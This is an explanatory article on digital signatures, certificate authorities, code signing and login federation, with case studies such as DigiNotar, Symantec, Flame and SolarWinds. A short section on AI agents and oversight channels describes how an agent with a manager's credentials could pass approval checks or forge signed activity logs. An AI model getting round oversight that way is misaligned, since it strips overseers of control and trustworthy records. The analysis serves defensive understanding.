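# How authentication infrastructure would hold up against capable AI agents

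## What makes a computer trust a website, a program or a user?

Authentication is how a computer establishes who is at the other end of a connection, who published a program or who is trying to log in. On the internet, almost all of it relies on digital signatures, certificates that tie signing keys to names, and the organisations that issue those certificates. Engineers designed these mechanisms with human criminals and spies in mind. Capable AI systems challenge them in a different way, because they can search software and mathematics for flaws and can also hold accounts and keys themselves. People also depend on these mechanisms to supervise AI. How well the mechanisms would hold up depends on the assumptions behind each one, which are easiest to see in a software update and a login at work.

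### Keys, hashes and signatures

A digital signature is a value that is made with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The owner keeps the private key secret and may publish the public key. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, approves three signature methods. The oldest, RSA, is simple enough to try with small numbers.

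The key's owner picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The owner also picks a public exponent, 3, and works out a private exponent, 7, chosen so that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To sign the number 4, the owner raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers 3 and 33, by raising 16 to the 3rd power and confirming that the remainder after dividing by 33 is 4. Signing requires the private exponent, and the obvious way for an outsider to find it is to split 33 into its two primes. That is easy for 33, but real keys use a number of 2,048 bits or more, which is over 600 decimal digits, and the method rests on the assumption that nobody can split such a number in any practical amount of time.

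Most messages are far too long to sign directly in this way, so the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. NIST requires that nobody be able to find an input that produces a chosen output, or to find two inputs that produce the same output. The second requirement matters because the signature covers only the short output. If someone could prepare two contracts with the same hash, a signature on the first would also be valid for the second.

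A valid signature shows that the message has not changed and that the signer had the private key, but it doesn't identify the signer. NIST points out that anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. Unless something ties the public key to its owner, forging a signature becomes "the problem of falsely claiming an identity".

### From a website's certificate to the root store

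A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website, company or device. The signature comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose certificates browsers and operating systems accept. A public key infrastructure (PKI) consists of these authorities and the rules and software for issuing, checking and withdrawing certificates.

The CA's signature needs checking too, which produces a chain of certificates. Let's Encrypt, a CA for websites, publishes its chain. A website with an RSA key receives a certificate signed by a key such as YR1. A second certificate, for YR1, is signed by Root YR, and a third, for Root YR, is signed by ISRG Root X1. The browser works upwards, checking each signature with the public key in the next certificate, until it reaches a key that is already on its own list, called the root store.

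Because of the extra levels, Let's Encrypt can keep its root keys offline and do its daily signing with lower keys such as YR1, which it can replace without asking every browser maker to change a list. Older roots can also sign newer ones. Let's Encrypt generated Root YR in September 2025 and says it is not yet in the root stores, but a browser that accepts the 2015 key, X1, will still accept Root YR.

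Besides the signatures, Chrome checks the certificate's dates, the quality of the algorithms and whether the certificate is the right type for a website, according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the browser's root store. Chrome also requires evidence that the certificate is in a transparency log, a public record that can be added to but not secretly changed. The web server must also prove during the connection that it has the matching private key, since the certificate is public and anyone can copy it.

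The root certificate at the top of the chain is signed with its own key, which is no evidence that it can be trusted. The browser accepts it because the browser's maker put it on a list of trusted roots, called the root store. Google adds and removes roots in Chrome "at its sole discretion", and most copies of the browser receive a change within 24 hours without the user doing anything. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, requires an audit of every CA at least once a year. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* will limit each CA owner to two roots from September 2027, and it phases out root keys more than 15 years old. These conditions matter because a CA in the root store can ordinarily vouch for any website in the world, so a site's visitors depend on CAs that the site has never dealt with.

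Before issuing an ordinary website certificate, a certificate authority (CA) verifies that the applicant controls the domain name. Typically, the CA gives the applicant a random value, the applicant publishes it on the website or in the domain's DNS records, and the CA looks for it there. Since March 2025, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a set of rules agreed by CAs and browser makers, has required CAs to confirm the result from more than one point on the network. A visitor to the site can conclude that its operator controlled the name when the CA checked, but not that the operator is honest.

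Sometimes a certificate becomes dangerous before it expires, usually because someone has obtained the private key. The CA can then revoke it, that is, withdraw it early, and publish the revocation in a signed list or through an online query service. Both methods work poorly. Google reports that lists can reach nearly 100 megabytes and that an attacker on the local network can block the queries. The queries also reveal people's browsing to a third party. By default, Chrome uses a condensed list that covers revoked CA certificates and website certificates revoked for the most serious reasons, such as a leaked key.

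The industry is shortening certificate lifetimes so that a bad certificate soon expires by itself. The Forum's maximum for a website certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced that Let's Encrypt would issue 160-hour certificates to any site that wants them, and gave unreliable revocation as a reason. With the CA's standard 90-day certificate, a stolen key can stay useful for up to 90 days. Let's Encrypt does not plan to make the short certificates its default, because sites that have not fully automated renewal would struggle to keep up.

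### A software update, from developer to laptop

Code signing applies the same tools to programs. Suppose a developer at a software company fixes a flaw and needs to get the fix to a laptop on the other side of the world. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes who takes part.

The developer writes and builds the new version. Users are trusting both the developer and the machines that store and build the code, because a signature covers whatever the build produces, including anything an intruder inserted beforehand. The developer then submits the result to a signer, who may work for the same company or another. The signer manages the private key and, before using it, checks who submitted the code and whether they were authorized to. Some companies require two or more people to approve. A CA has confirmed the signer's identity and issued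 a certificate for the signing key. A time stamp authority may also add a signed record of the date.

Microsoft's *Windows Update security* describes how an update reaches the laptop. The laptop first fetches a list of available updates over an encrypted connection. This connection accepts only certificates from Microsoft's own update issuer, a restriction known as pinning, whereas a browser would accept a certificate from any CA in its root store. The files then come from content delivery networks, which are servers that keep copies of popular files close to users, or even from other people's computers. Some of this traffic is unencrypted. Microsoft explains that encryption would protect a file only between the delivery network's machines and the laptop, so it could not show whether someone had altered the file on those machines. The laptop therefore checks the signature and hash of every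 file before installing it. Because an altered file would fail this check, the laptop doesn't have to trust the servers and computers that deliver the files with their contents, although they can still lose or delay an update.

The last party is the verifier, the software on the laptop that checks the signature. It uses keys already installed there, so the user is also trusting the manufacturer and any administrator who has since changed those keys.

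### An employee logs in

Suppose an employee wants to see a payslip on an outside payroll company's website. The employer uses an identity provider, a service that logs users in and signs tokens that other services accept. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) call this arrangement federation.

1. The employee opens the payroll site, and the browser checks the site's certificate as above.
2. The payroll site holds no password for the employee. It sends the browser on to the identity provider.
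3. The employee types a password there and confirms the login on a phone.
4. The identity provider creates a signed token stating who has logged in. NIST calls it an assertion.
5. The browser carries the token back to the payroll site, which checks the signature with the identity provider's public key, and also checks that the token is recent and meant for this site.
6. The payroll site gives the browser an access token, a piece of data that grants access to whoever presents it, usually for a limited time. The browser presents it with each later request, so the employee need not log in again for every page.

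The access token in the last step is often a "bearer token", which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that works for any party that has it. The holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so a copy works as well as the original until the token expires.

The payroll company trusts the identity provider to recognise the employee and to guard its signing key, because anyone with that key could get into every service that accepts the provider's tokens. Both companies trust the employee's laptop and phone. They also trust the help desk, which does not appear in the six steps. When an employee loses the phone, someone at the help desk registers a new one, and at that moment the account's security depends on whether that person can tell the employee from an impostor.

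### The five conditions

The update and the login look quite different, but both are safe only if the same five things are true.

1. The mathematics is sound. Nobody can make a valid signature without the private key, or find two files with the same hash. NIST does not expect the methods in its 2023 standard to resist a large quantum computer. Resisting one is the purpose of post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods.
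2. The checking software is correct. The verifier on the laptop and the token check at the payroll company must refuse everything that they ought to refuse. A program that skips a step will accept forgeries however good the mathematics is, and NIST warns that following its standard does not make a particular implementation secure.
3. The private key stays secret. A signature made with a thief's copy passes the same check as one from the owner. Passwords and access tokens belong here as well, since they too work for whoever has them. Some owners keep their keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses a private key without letting the key leave it.
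4. The issuer identifies applicants correctly. This applies to the CA that issues a certificate, to the signer who accepts code from a developer and to the identity provider that logs an employee in. Mozilla requires CAs to confirm whatever an applicant tells them through an independent source or a second channel.
5. The people who can override or reset the system are not deceived. The help desk is the plainest case. Managers who approve a release have similar power, as do administrators. On ordinary web connections Chrome accepts root certificates that an administrator has added to a computer, so a single misled administrator could give a stranger the standing of a CA throughout a company.

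An attacker needs only one of these conditions to fail, and strengthening one does nothing for the others. A longer key, for example, doesn't protect against help desk staff who are easily fooled. Cooper and colleagues list five threats to code signing that overlap heavily with these conditions: stolen keys, unauthorised certificates, misplaced trust in certificates or keys, signatures on malicious code, and insecure cryptography. The list has no separate entry for a bug in the verifier. This is a notable gap, because such a bug can undo careful work by everyone else in the chain.

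The damage also differs greatly in scale. An attacker who deceives a help desk may take over one account, and another reset repairs it. A leaked signing key affects everyone who accepts it, until they stop. A break in the mathematics would affect every user of the algorithm at once, and replacing it across the internet would take years.

### Trust anchors, AI agents and oversight channels

Each of these checks ultimately depends on a trust anchor, which is a key, device, organisation or person that the system trusts without further proof. Engineers mostly use the term for root certificates. Cooper and colleagues observe that such an anchor is only as trustworthy as the way people install, store and manage it. In the wider sense, a help-desk employee who can reset any account is also a trust anchor.

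An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and networks. It authenticates with keys and access tokens, as a person's browser does. NIST's definition of a party to a signature covers individuals, organisations, devices and processes. A signature is computed the same way for all of them, so if a person and an AI agent have the same key, the signature doesn't show which of them used it.

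An oversight channel is any path by which people learn what an AI system is doing, approve its actions or order it to stop. Each of these is a message, and the machine that receives it has to check whether it is genuine. Suppose an AI agent may install software on a company's servers only after a manager approves. The server checks only a token or a signature, so it will accept the same token from an intruder, or from the agent itself if the agent has obtained the manager's credentials. Similarly, whoever controls the key that signs an activity log can write false entries that pass every check. If the check on a stop order is too loose, a stranger can halt the system, and if the check is broken or the key is lost, the system may reject a real order from the people in charge. NIST notes that a signature can serve as evidence to a third party that a particular signer produced it. That evidence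 is only as good as the proof that the key was the signer's and that nobody else could use it. Careful rules for when to send an approval, a log entry or a stop order therefore cannot make up for weak authentication.

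## How have certificate authorities been deceived or broken into?

Certificate authorities (CAs) have signed false certificates for different reasons. At one CA, an intruder took over the servers. At others, employees or business partners skipped the checks on applicants. Researchers have also shown that an outsider could make those checks give the wrong result even when the CA followed the rules exactly. Nobody had to break the mathematics of digital signatures in any of these cases.

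### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide, and it also issued certificates for Dutch government services. In 2011 an intruder gained control of all eight of its CA servers. The intruder entered the company's network on 17 June, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) lists 531 false certificates but describes the list as incomplete.

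DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), so an intruder who controlled the servers could sign certificates only with keys that were active. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, after which the module signed what the CA server sent it. The company had almost no records of when staff had used the cards, but investigators found that some servers had been signing revocation lists automatically, which requires an active key. The card for certificates used in shop payments reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. If so, the intruder could not have signed anything with the key it activated.

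The condition that failed was the secrecy of the private key, though not in the usual sense. The keys may never have left the module, but the intruder could still use them, which is nearly as good as having a copy for someone who wants false certificates.

DigiNotar ran a daily automated test that compared issued certificates with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it showed a mismatch. According to Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, the company revoked 128 certificates at once, found another 129 the next day and revoked 75 more on 27 July. By the end of the month, its employees thought they had contained the incident.

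They had missed a certificate that was valid for Google's sites, because the CA had no record of it. From 4 August someone used it on a large scale to pose as Google to people in Iran. DigiNotar's status service would have returned "good" to any browser that checked the certificate, since it normally gave that answer for certificates it had no record of. On 28 August a Gmail user reported on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome used pinning for Google's own sites, as Windows does when it fetches its list of updates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

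The first false certificates went unnoticed for nine days and the Google one for seven weeks. Even this late discovery was fortunate, because a false certificate for a site without this extra protection would have produced no warning, and the intruder had made certificates for dozens of other names.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that requests to the status service about the Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They call this count a very rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some old browsers never sent such requests. The attack may have exposed passwords and the contents of e-mails. Prins warned that the attacker could also have copied the login cookies that keep a user signed in, and urged users in Iran to log out and back in or, better, to change their passwords.

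DigiNotar could not repair the damage by revoking the fraudulent certificates it knew about. The intruder had tampered with its logs, which were stored on servers the intruder controlled, so a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out other fraudulent certificates. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. However, the certificates for government services were not revoked until 28 September.

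### Checking who controls a domain

Breaking into a CA takes weeks of work, but anyone who can pass the CA's check on applicants gets a certificate without doing so. For an ordinary website certificate, the CA usually asks the applicant to publish a random value on the website or in the domain's records in DNS, the public directory that translates names into network addresses, and then checks that the value is there. Some CAs have instead e-mailed a value to an address associated with the domain and waited for a reply.

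Both methods assume that the CA is communicating with the real domain. But the CA's request crosses networks it doesn't control, and someone who can divert that traffic can answer in place of the real site. The CA can then misidentify the applicant even if it follows its procedure perfectly. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) describes tests of five CAs: Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign. Two looked for the value on the website and three used e-mail. All five had automated the process, and none had any defence against diverted traffic.

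The repair works because a diversion often affects only part of the internet. Networks in one region may send their traffic to the impostor while networks elsewhere still reach the real site. The CA therefore places computers in several locations that are far apart in network terms, since two machines in one data centre would probably both be diverted to the impostor. Each computer looks up the domain and fetches the random value for itself, and the CA issues the certificate only if enough of them get the same correct answer as its main system. An attacker now has to mislead widely separated networks at the same time, which is much harder and much more likely to attract attention.

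Let's Encrypt has checked this way since February 2020. *F-PKI* (2021) points out that this did little for website owners at the time, because an attacker could apply to another CA that still checked from one place, and browsers would accept the certificate too. A better check protects a site only when every CA has to use it, so the industry-wide requirement of March 2025 matters more than the earlier voluntary adoption.

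Checking from several places doesn't help when someone has taken over the site's server or the account that manages its DNS records, because the wrong answer is then the same everywhere. It also doesn't correct mistakes in the CA's own software. DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, had such a mistake in its systems for about five years. One of its methods asked the customer to create a DNS record named after the random value, with an underscore in front. The underscore separates these records from names that ordinary users of a shared domain can create. After a redesign in 2019, one path through DigiCert's software left the underscore out, and no later step checked for it. Engineers removed the fault during a later clean-up without knowing it had existed, and the company investigated only when an outsider reported a possible problem in July 2024. In the company's incident report, *DigiCert*,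 Rowley counted 83,267 affected certificates that were still valid.

### Symantec and Entrust

Symantec was far larger than DigiNotar and, in January 2015, had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that between April 2009 and September 2015, Symantec employees made many test certificates for domains that the company did not own and had not checked. One was for www.google.com. Symantec dismissed three employees and changed its procedures.

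Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, revealed a second problem on 19 January 2017 when he posted evidence of more faulty certificates. Symantec had allowed outside companies to approve applicants on its behalf, and Symantec's *Issue T* dates the faulty certificates from this programme to between January 2010 and January 2017. Google wrote that the count had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000 as its staff asked more questions, and that Symantec had not properly supervised at least four companies that could issue certificates.

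The larger figure, 30,000, seems to cover nearly all the unexpired certificates that Symantec's four main partners had issued, whether or not the holders were genuine. Symantec's list of those partners' active certificates adds up to 31,489. Most of the holders may well have been genuine, but nobody could say which ones were.

In both episodes, the condition that failed was the correct identification of applicants, and it failed for six or seven years. Google described the partner problems as "trivially identifiable" from information that was public or that Symantec had supplied. Auditors had reported in 2015 that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that Symantec had failed to review its logs. Mozilla admits it did not object when it received those audits.

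Removing Symantec was slow because so many sites depended on it. Google argued that an immediate ban would cause error messages across the web and teach people to ignore them. Some website owners thought that even a gradual removal was unfair, and one complained on the discussion list that Google was punishing more than 30,000 "innocent bystanders". Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) scheduled Chrome to reject the older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's post. Firefox followed a similar schedule, and Symantec sold the business to DigiCert. By contrast, most browser makers had dropped DigiNotar, a small CA, within a week of the first public warning. Browser makers can't remove a CA with a third of the market that quickly, regardless of the quality of its work.

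Entrust lost its place because it made many small errors and corrected them late. There was no known case of a stranger obtaining a certificate from it for someone else's site, and none of the five conditions had demonstrably failed. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* describes one error from March 2024, when Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome, alerted the company to a link missing from its "extended validation" certificates, which involve more checks on the organisation behind a site. The fault affected about 26,668 certificates, all of the extended validation certificates Entrust had issued since it adopted a rule change.

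The missing link was harmless in itself, but the rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates. Mozilla found that Entrust had revoked only 14,736 of them, or 55%, by 1 May. In a separate incident, Entrust chose not to revoke 6,008 certificates with a different error. Wilson, who works on Mozilla's root store, asked the company for a credible plan by 7 June. Three weeks after that deadline, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve.

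Browser makers can't watch a CA at work, so how it handles small, public mistakes is some of the best evidence they have of how it would handle a serious one. In its handling of a missing link, Entrust had shown that it would put its customers' convenience ahead of the rules.

### How Certificate Transparency works

When DigiNotar's servers signed false certificates for other companies' sites, the owners of those sites had no way to find out. Engineers introduced Certificate Transparency partly in response. It makes certificate authorities publish their certificates in logs run by several independent organisations.

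1. Before it issues a certificate, the CA sends the contents to more than one log.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the public record.
3. The CA attaches the timestamps to the certificate.
4. The browser checks them when someone visits the site. Many browsers refuse a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs.
5. Each log adds the new certificate to its record and publishes a signed summary of everything in it.
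6. Site owners, or monitoring services that work for them, search the logs for their own names. An owner who finds a certificate that nobody requested can demand its revocation.

The summary in the fifth step is the single hash at the top of a structure called a hash tree. Suppose a log contains eight certificates, A to H. The log hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes, for AB, CD, EF and GH. Repeating this leaves two, for ABCD and EFGH, and a final round leaves one.

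To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends three hashes, those of D, AB and EFGH, instead of all eight certificates. The person checking hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH to get the top hash. If this matches the top hash the log has signed, C is in the log. Faking the proof would require a different input with the same hash, which a sound hash function rules out.

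Three hashes are enough because eight can be halved three times before one item is left. Doubling the size of the log adds only one more hash, so the proof for a log with 2^30 entries (about a billion) takes 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 960 bytes. The same structure makes it hard to change the log secretly. If the operator deletes or alters an old entry, the top hash changes, and anyone who kept an earlier top hash can demand proof that the new log still contains everything in the old one. People do have to compare the top hashes they have received, since a dishonest operator could otherwise show different logs to different audiences.

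Browser makers have also used the logs' timestamps to tell old certificates from new ones, as Chrome did when it stopped accepting new Entrust certificates. These timestamps are harder for a CA to falsify than the date it writes in a certificate, because someone else runs the log.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

These measures expose false certificates but do not prevent them. A log accepts a false certificate just as it accepts a genuine one, and browsers then accept it too until someone notices and acts. The logs do not show when a private key has been stolen, because the thief uses the certificate that is already logged.

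A 2025 case at Fina, a small Croatian CA, showed that improperly issued certificates can go unnoticed for a long time. The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up other addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said that someone had entered the address by mistake while it was testing its systems. It had not checked whether the applicant controlled the address, so the condition that failed was again the correct identification of applicants.

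The first certificate dates from 18 February 2024, and the first public report from 1 September 2025. For more than 18 months, the evidence was in logs that anyone could read. Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to find it, since it operates logs and alerts its customers to certificates they didn't ask for. It admits that its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, that it had too many certificates to review the alerts by hand, and that it had therefore not switched alerts on for all of its domains. When outsiders reported the problem, Cloudflare's staff misjudged the first two messages. They responded to the third, *Incident Report*, which Zhang (2025) had posted to a public mailing list.

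Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina says it destroyed the private keys, but nobody outside Fina can verify this. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not accept Fina by default, but Microsoft's root store did. The blog Unmitigated Risk counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina authority involved. A CA with so few certificates could therefore vouch for any site or address to software that relied on Microsoft's list, and Windows users seem to have gained little from trusting it.

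Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Most programs that use its lookup service don't require evidence that a certificate is in a log, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked.

### Why revocation often comes late

Once someone has found a bad certificate, the CA has to revoke it and browsers have to learn that it did. Chrome's condensed list deals with part of the second problem, but getting CAs to revoke bad certificates has proved surprisingly hard.

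CAs must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if they did not properly check control of the domain, and within five days for many lesser faults. They often miss these deadlines. In March 2020, a bug required Let's Encrypt to revoke about 2.7 million certificates. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations* reports that Let's Encrypt revoked 1,706,505 by the deadline but not the other 1,003,596, because many were still in use and it feared breaking the sites. The last of these remained valid until the end of May.

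DigiCert had the same problem in 2024, when the missing underscore meant it had to revoke 83,267 certificates within a day. Rowley wrote that hospitals, telecommunications networks and cloud services could not install replacements in time without serious interruptions. Some customers went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked revocation. The company then talked about having every certificate replaced within 120 hours, which irritated other participants, who pointed out that the rule allows only 24.

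These CAs had to choose between breaking a rule and cutting off a hospital's website, so they were not simply being lax. The rule depended on every customer being able to replace a certificate within a day, but many customers had never set up a way to do so.

Software makers can sometimes act faster. In the 1.1.1.1 case, Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it, while Fina took about 18 hours to finish revoking them. Such blocking works for a dozen certificates in a well-publicised incident, but it is not a realistic answer to the theft of a key from an ordinary company, which may never discover the theft.

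### Shorter lifetimes

Unlike revocation, expiry works without anyone having to send a message. In the vote on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 CAs supported a shorter maximum certificate lifetime, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* sets out the schedule, and the last column below gives the average time a stolen key would stay useful.

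| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The averages assume that a thief is equally likely to copy the key on any day of the certificate's life, that the site uses each certificate until it expires, and that revocation achieves nothing. On average, the theft then happens halfway through and leaves half of the lifetime, or 398 ÷ 2 = 199 days under the old limit and 47 ÷ 2 = 23.5 days under the final one. If the site instead replaces each certificate two-thirds of the way through, a stolen certificate always has at least a third of its lifetime left, and the average for a 47-day certificate rises to about 31 days. The reduction from the old limit to the final one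 is 88% under either replacement schedule.

Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from a mistaken check on an applicant, because a CA may reuse an earlier check when it issues a new certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC22* (2019) noted that a CA could at that time use an 825-day-old check to issue a certificate valid for another 825 days, so an error could persist for four and a half years. By 2029 the limits will be 10 days for the check and 47 days for the certificate, or 57 days in total.

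Short certificate lifetimes work best against an intruder who steals a key and doesn't keep access to the server. They would hardly affect some other attacks. An intruder who remains on a website's server can copy each new key, and one who controls a CA can issue new certificates at will. If the false Google certificate that DigiNotar issued on 10 July 2011 had had a 47-day life, it would have expired on 26 August, only three days before it was revoked and after more than three weeks of heavy use.

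Shorter certificate lifetimes would have made a greater difference to the removal of Symantec. Google rejected only new Entrust certificates and left existing ones alone, which is the least disruptive way to drop a CA. The old certificates can stay in use for more than a year if they last 398 days, but they expire within seven weeks if they last 47, which makes even a very large CA easier to remove. The industry could also change its signature algorithms more quickly, which will help with the move to the post-quantum certificates that Cloudflare and Chrome have begun to test.

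Shorter certificate lifetimes make organisations more dependent on automated renewal. A 398-day certificate must be renewed about once a year, and a 47-day one about eight times. In *PKI Under Pressure*, Silwer (2026) reports a survey of 300 IT and security leaders in which 75% named downtime or outages among the consequences of certificate problems. About 76% had automated renewal, but only 44% had automated revocation. Silwer works for HID Global, which commissioned the survey and sells certificate management, so the figures may well overstate the problem. Still, an organisation that renews its certificates by hand will have far more chances to miss a renewal.

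Automation also creates a new target. The renewal program has to answer the CA's check by itself, so it needs permission to change the website or its DNS records, and an intruder who takes it over can obtain genuine certificates. Shorter certificate lifetimes also make a site more dependent on its CA. If the site renews two-thirds of the way through each certificate's life, a 398-day certificate leaves about 133 days to recover from a failed renewal, and a 47-day one leaves about 16. With 47-day certificates, a three-week CA outage would start to take down customers' sites unless they had already arranged to switch to another CA.

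The trade still looks worthwhile. Revocation has repeatedly stalled because customers could not replace their certificates quickly, and the automation that renews a certificate every few weeks can also replace one in an emergency. A failed renewal also shows visitors an error that the owner soon hears about, while the use of a stolen key gives no such warning.

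## What has gone wrong with signed software?

A signature on a program shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is safe. Windows is more lenient with signed programs than with unsigned ones, so criminals and spies want signatures on their malware. They have obtained signatures in three ways, each of which needs a different fix: getting hold of a publisher's private key or a certificate in its name, forging a signature, and altering a program before its publisher signed it.

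### Stuxnet's stolen keys

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at the Iranian uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It installed drivers, which are programs with deep access to Windows, and Windows accepted them because they had valid signatures. One driver was signed with a private key stolen from Realtek, and another, which researchers found in July 2010, with a key stolen from JMicron. Both companies design chips in Taiwan. How the thieves got the keys has never become public, but the companies had offices in the same business park, and some researchers suspected a physical break-in.

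VeriSign, the CA that had issued both certificates, revoked them that July. Realtek's had already expired in June, but the driver's signature was still valid. Windows accepts a signature after the certificate expires if a time stamp authority recorded that the publisher signed the program before then. Otherwise, old programs would start to fail the check whenever a publisher's certificate ran out. The same rule applies to malware, so its signature can stay valid indefinitely unless the CA revokes the certificate with an effective date before the malware was signed.

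Certificate authorities (CAs) often fail to revoke certificates used to sign malware. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files and found 11,797 certificates from public CAs that had been used to sign malware. The CAs had revoked only 2,072 of them, or about 18%. Of the revoked certificates on time-stamped files, 24% had an effective revocation date that was too late, which left the signatures on some of the malware valid.

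Sometimes a CA can no longer revoke a certificate. By default, Windows requires the revocation notice to be signed with the key that issued the certificate, but the CA may have had to destroy that key once the key's certificate expired. Zhao and colleagues call the result a "ghost certificate" and found 3,789 that met the conditions, or 39% of the abused certificates that were still unrevoked. In total, 91,346 malware files still passed Microsoft's checking tool. Every file in the study was already recognised by at least three antivirus engines, so many computers would have blocked them anyway, and the study can't count malware that antivirus software has missed.

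The owner of a stolen key may not notice the theft. About 78% of the stolen certificates in the study were still used to sign harmless software afterwards, and malware signed with them circulated for an average of 66 days before the scanning service VirusTotal first detected it.

### Flame's forged signature

Flame was a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It could spread within a network by posing as a Windows update, with a signature that traced back to Microsoft. The attackers produced that signature by exploiting a weakness in MD5, an old hash function, without stealing a Microsoft key.

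To reuse a signature, a forger needs two inputs with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash. That is 2^64 for MD5, which has 128 bits, and 2^128 for SHA-256, the 256-bit function most signers use today. MD5 was much weaker than this in practice because mathematicians had found shortcuts. Researchers published two inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and in 2008 another team used such a pair to make a false CA certificate as a demonstration.

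Microsoft was still using MD5 in a minor service that gave business customers certificates for managing their software licences. The attackers made their own certificate that could sign programs, and obtained a licensing certificate from Microsoft with the same hash, so Microsoft's signature was valid for both. MD5's weakness made this forgery possible, but Microsoft had also designed the service badly. Its certificates chained to a root that Windows trusted for software, and versions of Windows older than Vista would have accepted a program signed with an ordinary licensing certificate, without any forgery.

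In June 2012 Microsoft stopped trusting the CA certificates behind the service, then restricted Windows Update to a dedicated issuer. According to Zhao and colleagues, such attacks have been largely impractical since Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013. Researchers had published the first pair of inputs with the same MD5 hash nine years earlier.

### SolarWinds' altered build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In 2019, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service entered SolarWinds' network. They placed a program on the server that built Orion. When a build began, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and it restored the original afterwards, so developers who looked at the stored source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds then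 signed the finished product as usual.

SolarWinds distributed the altered updates to its Orion software between March and June 2020, and about 18,000 customers received one. The intruders went on to break into the networks of only a small share of those customers, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The alteration remained secret until December, when the security firm FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to Orion.

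None of the five conditions for a safe signature had clearly failed. The mathematics was sound, the key was secret, and the certificate belonged to the right company. The customers' computers checked the signature correctly. The signer had also identified the source of the code correctly, since it did come from SolarWinds' build server. The signature correctly identified who had published the update, but customers had taken it to mean that the update was safe.

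### The deception of DigiCert's support staff

On 2 April 2026 someone posing as a customer used chat to send DigiCert's support staff a malicious program disguised as a screenshot. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that DigiCert's defences blocked it four times before a fifth attempt infected a support analyst's computer. The company found the infection on 3 April, removed it and concluded that it had contained the incident.

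A second analyst's computer became infected on 4 April. It lacked DigiCert's usual monitoring software, and the investigators had not checked whether everyone exposed to the file had the software, according to *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026). The intruder kept access to the computer for ten days, until 14 April. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* gives the duration as "almost two weeks".

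From there the intruder reached the support portal, where analysts can view an account as the customer sees it. Analysts can't place or manage orders in this view, but they could see the initialization codes for code-signing certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. Such a code and an approved order were enough to collect the certificate, and the intruder collected several customers' certificates this way. These were extended validation certificates, for which DigiCert had checked each customer's organisation with extra care.

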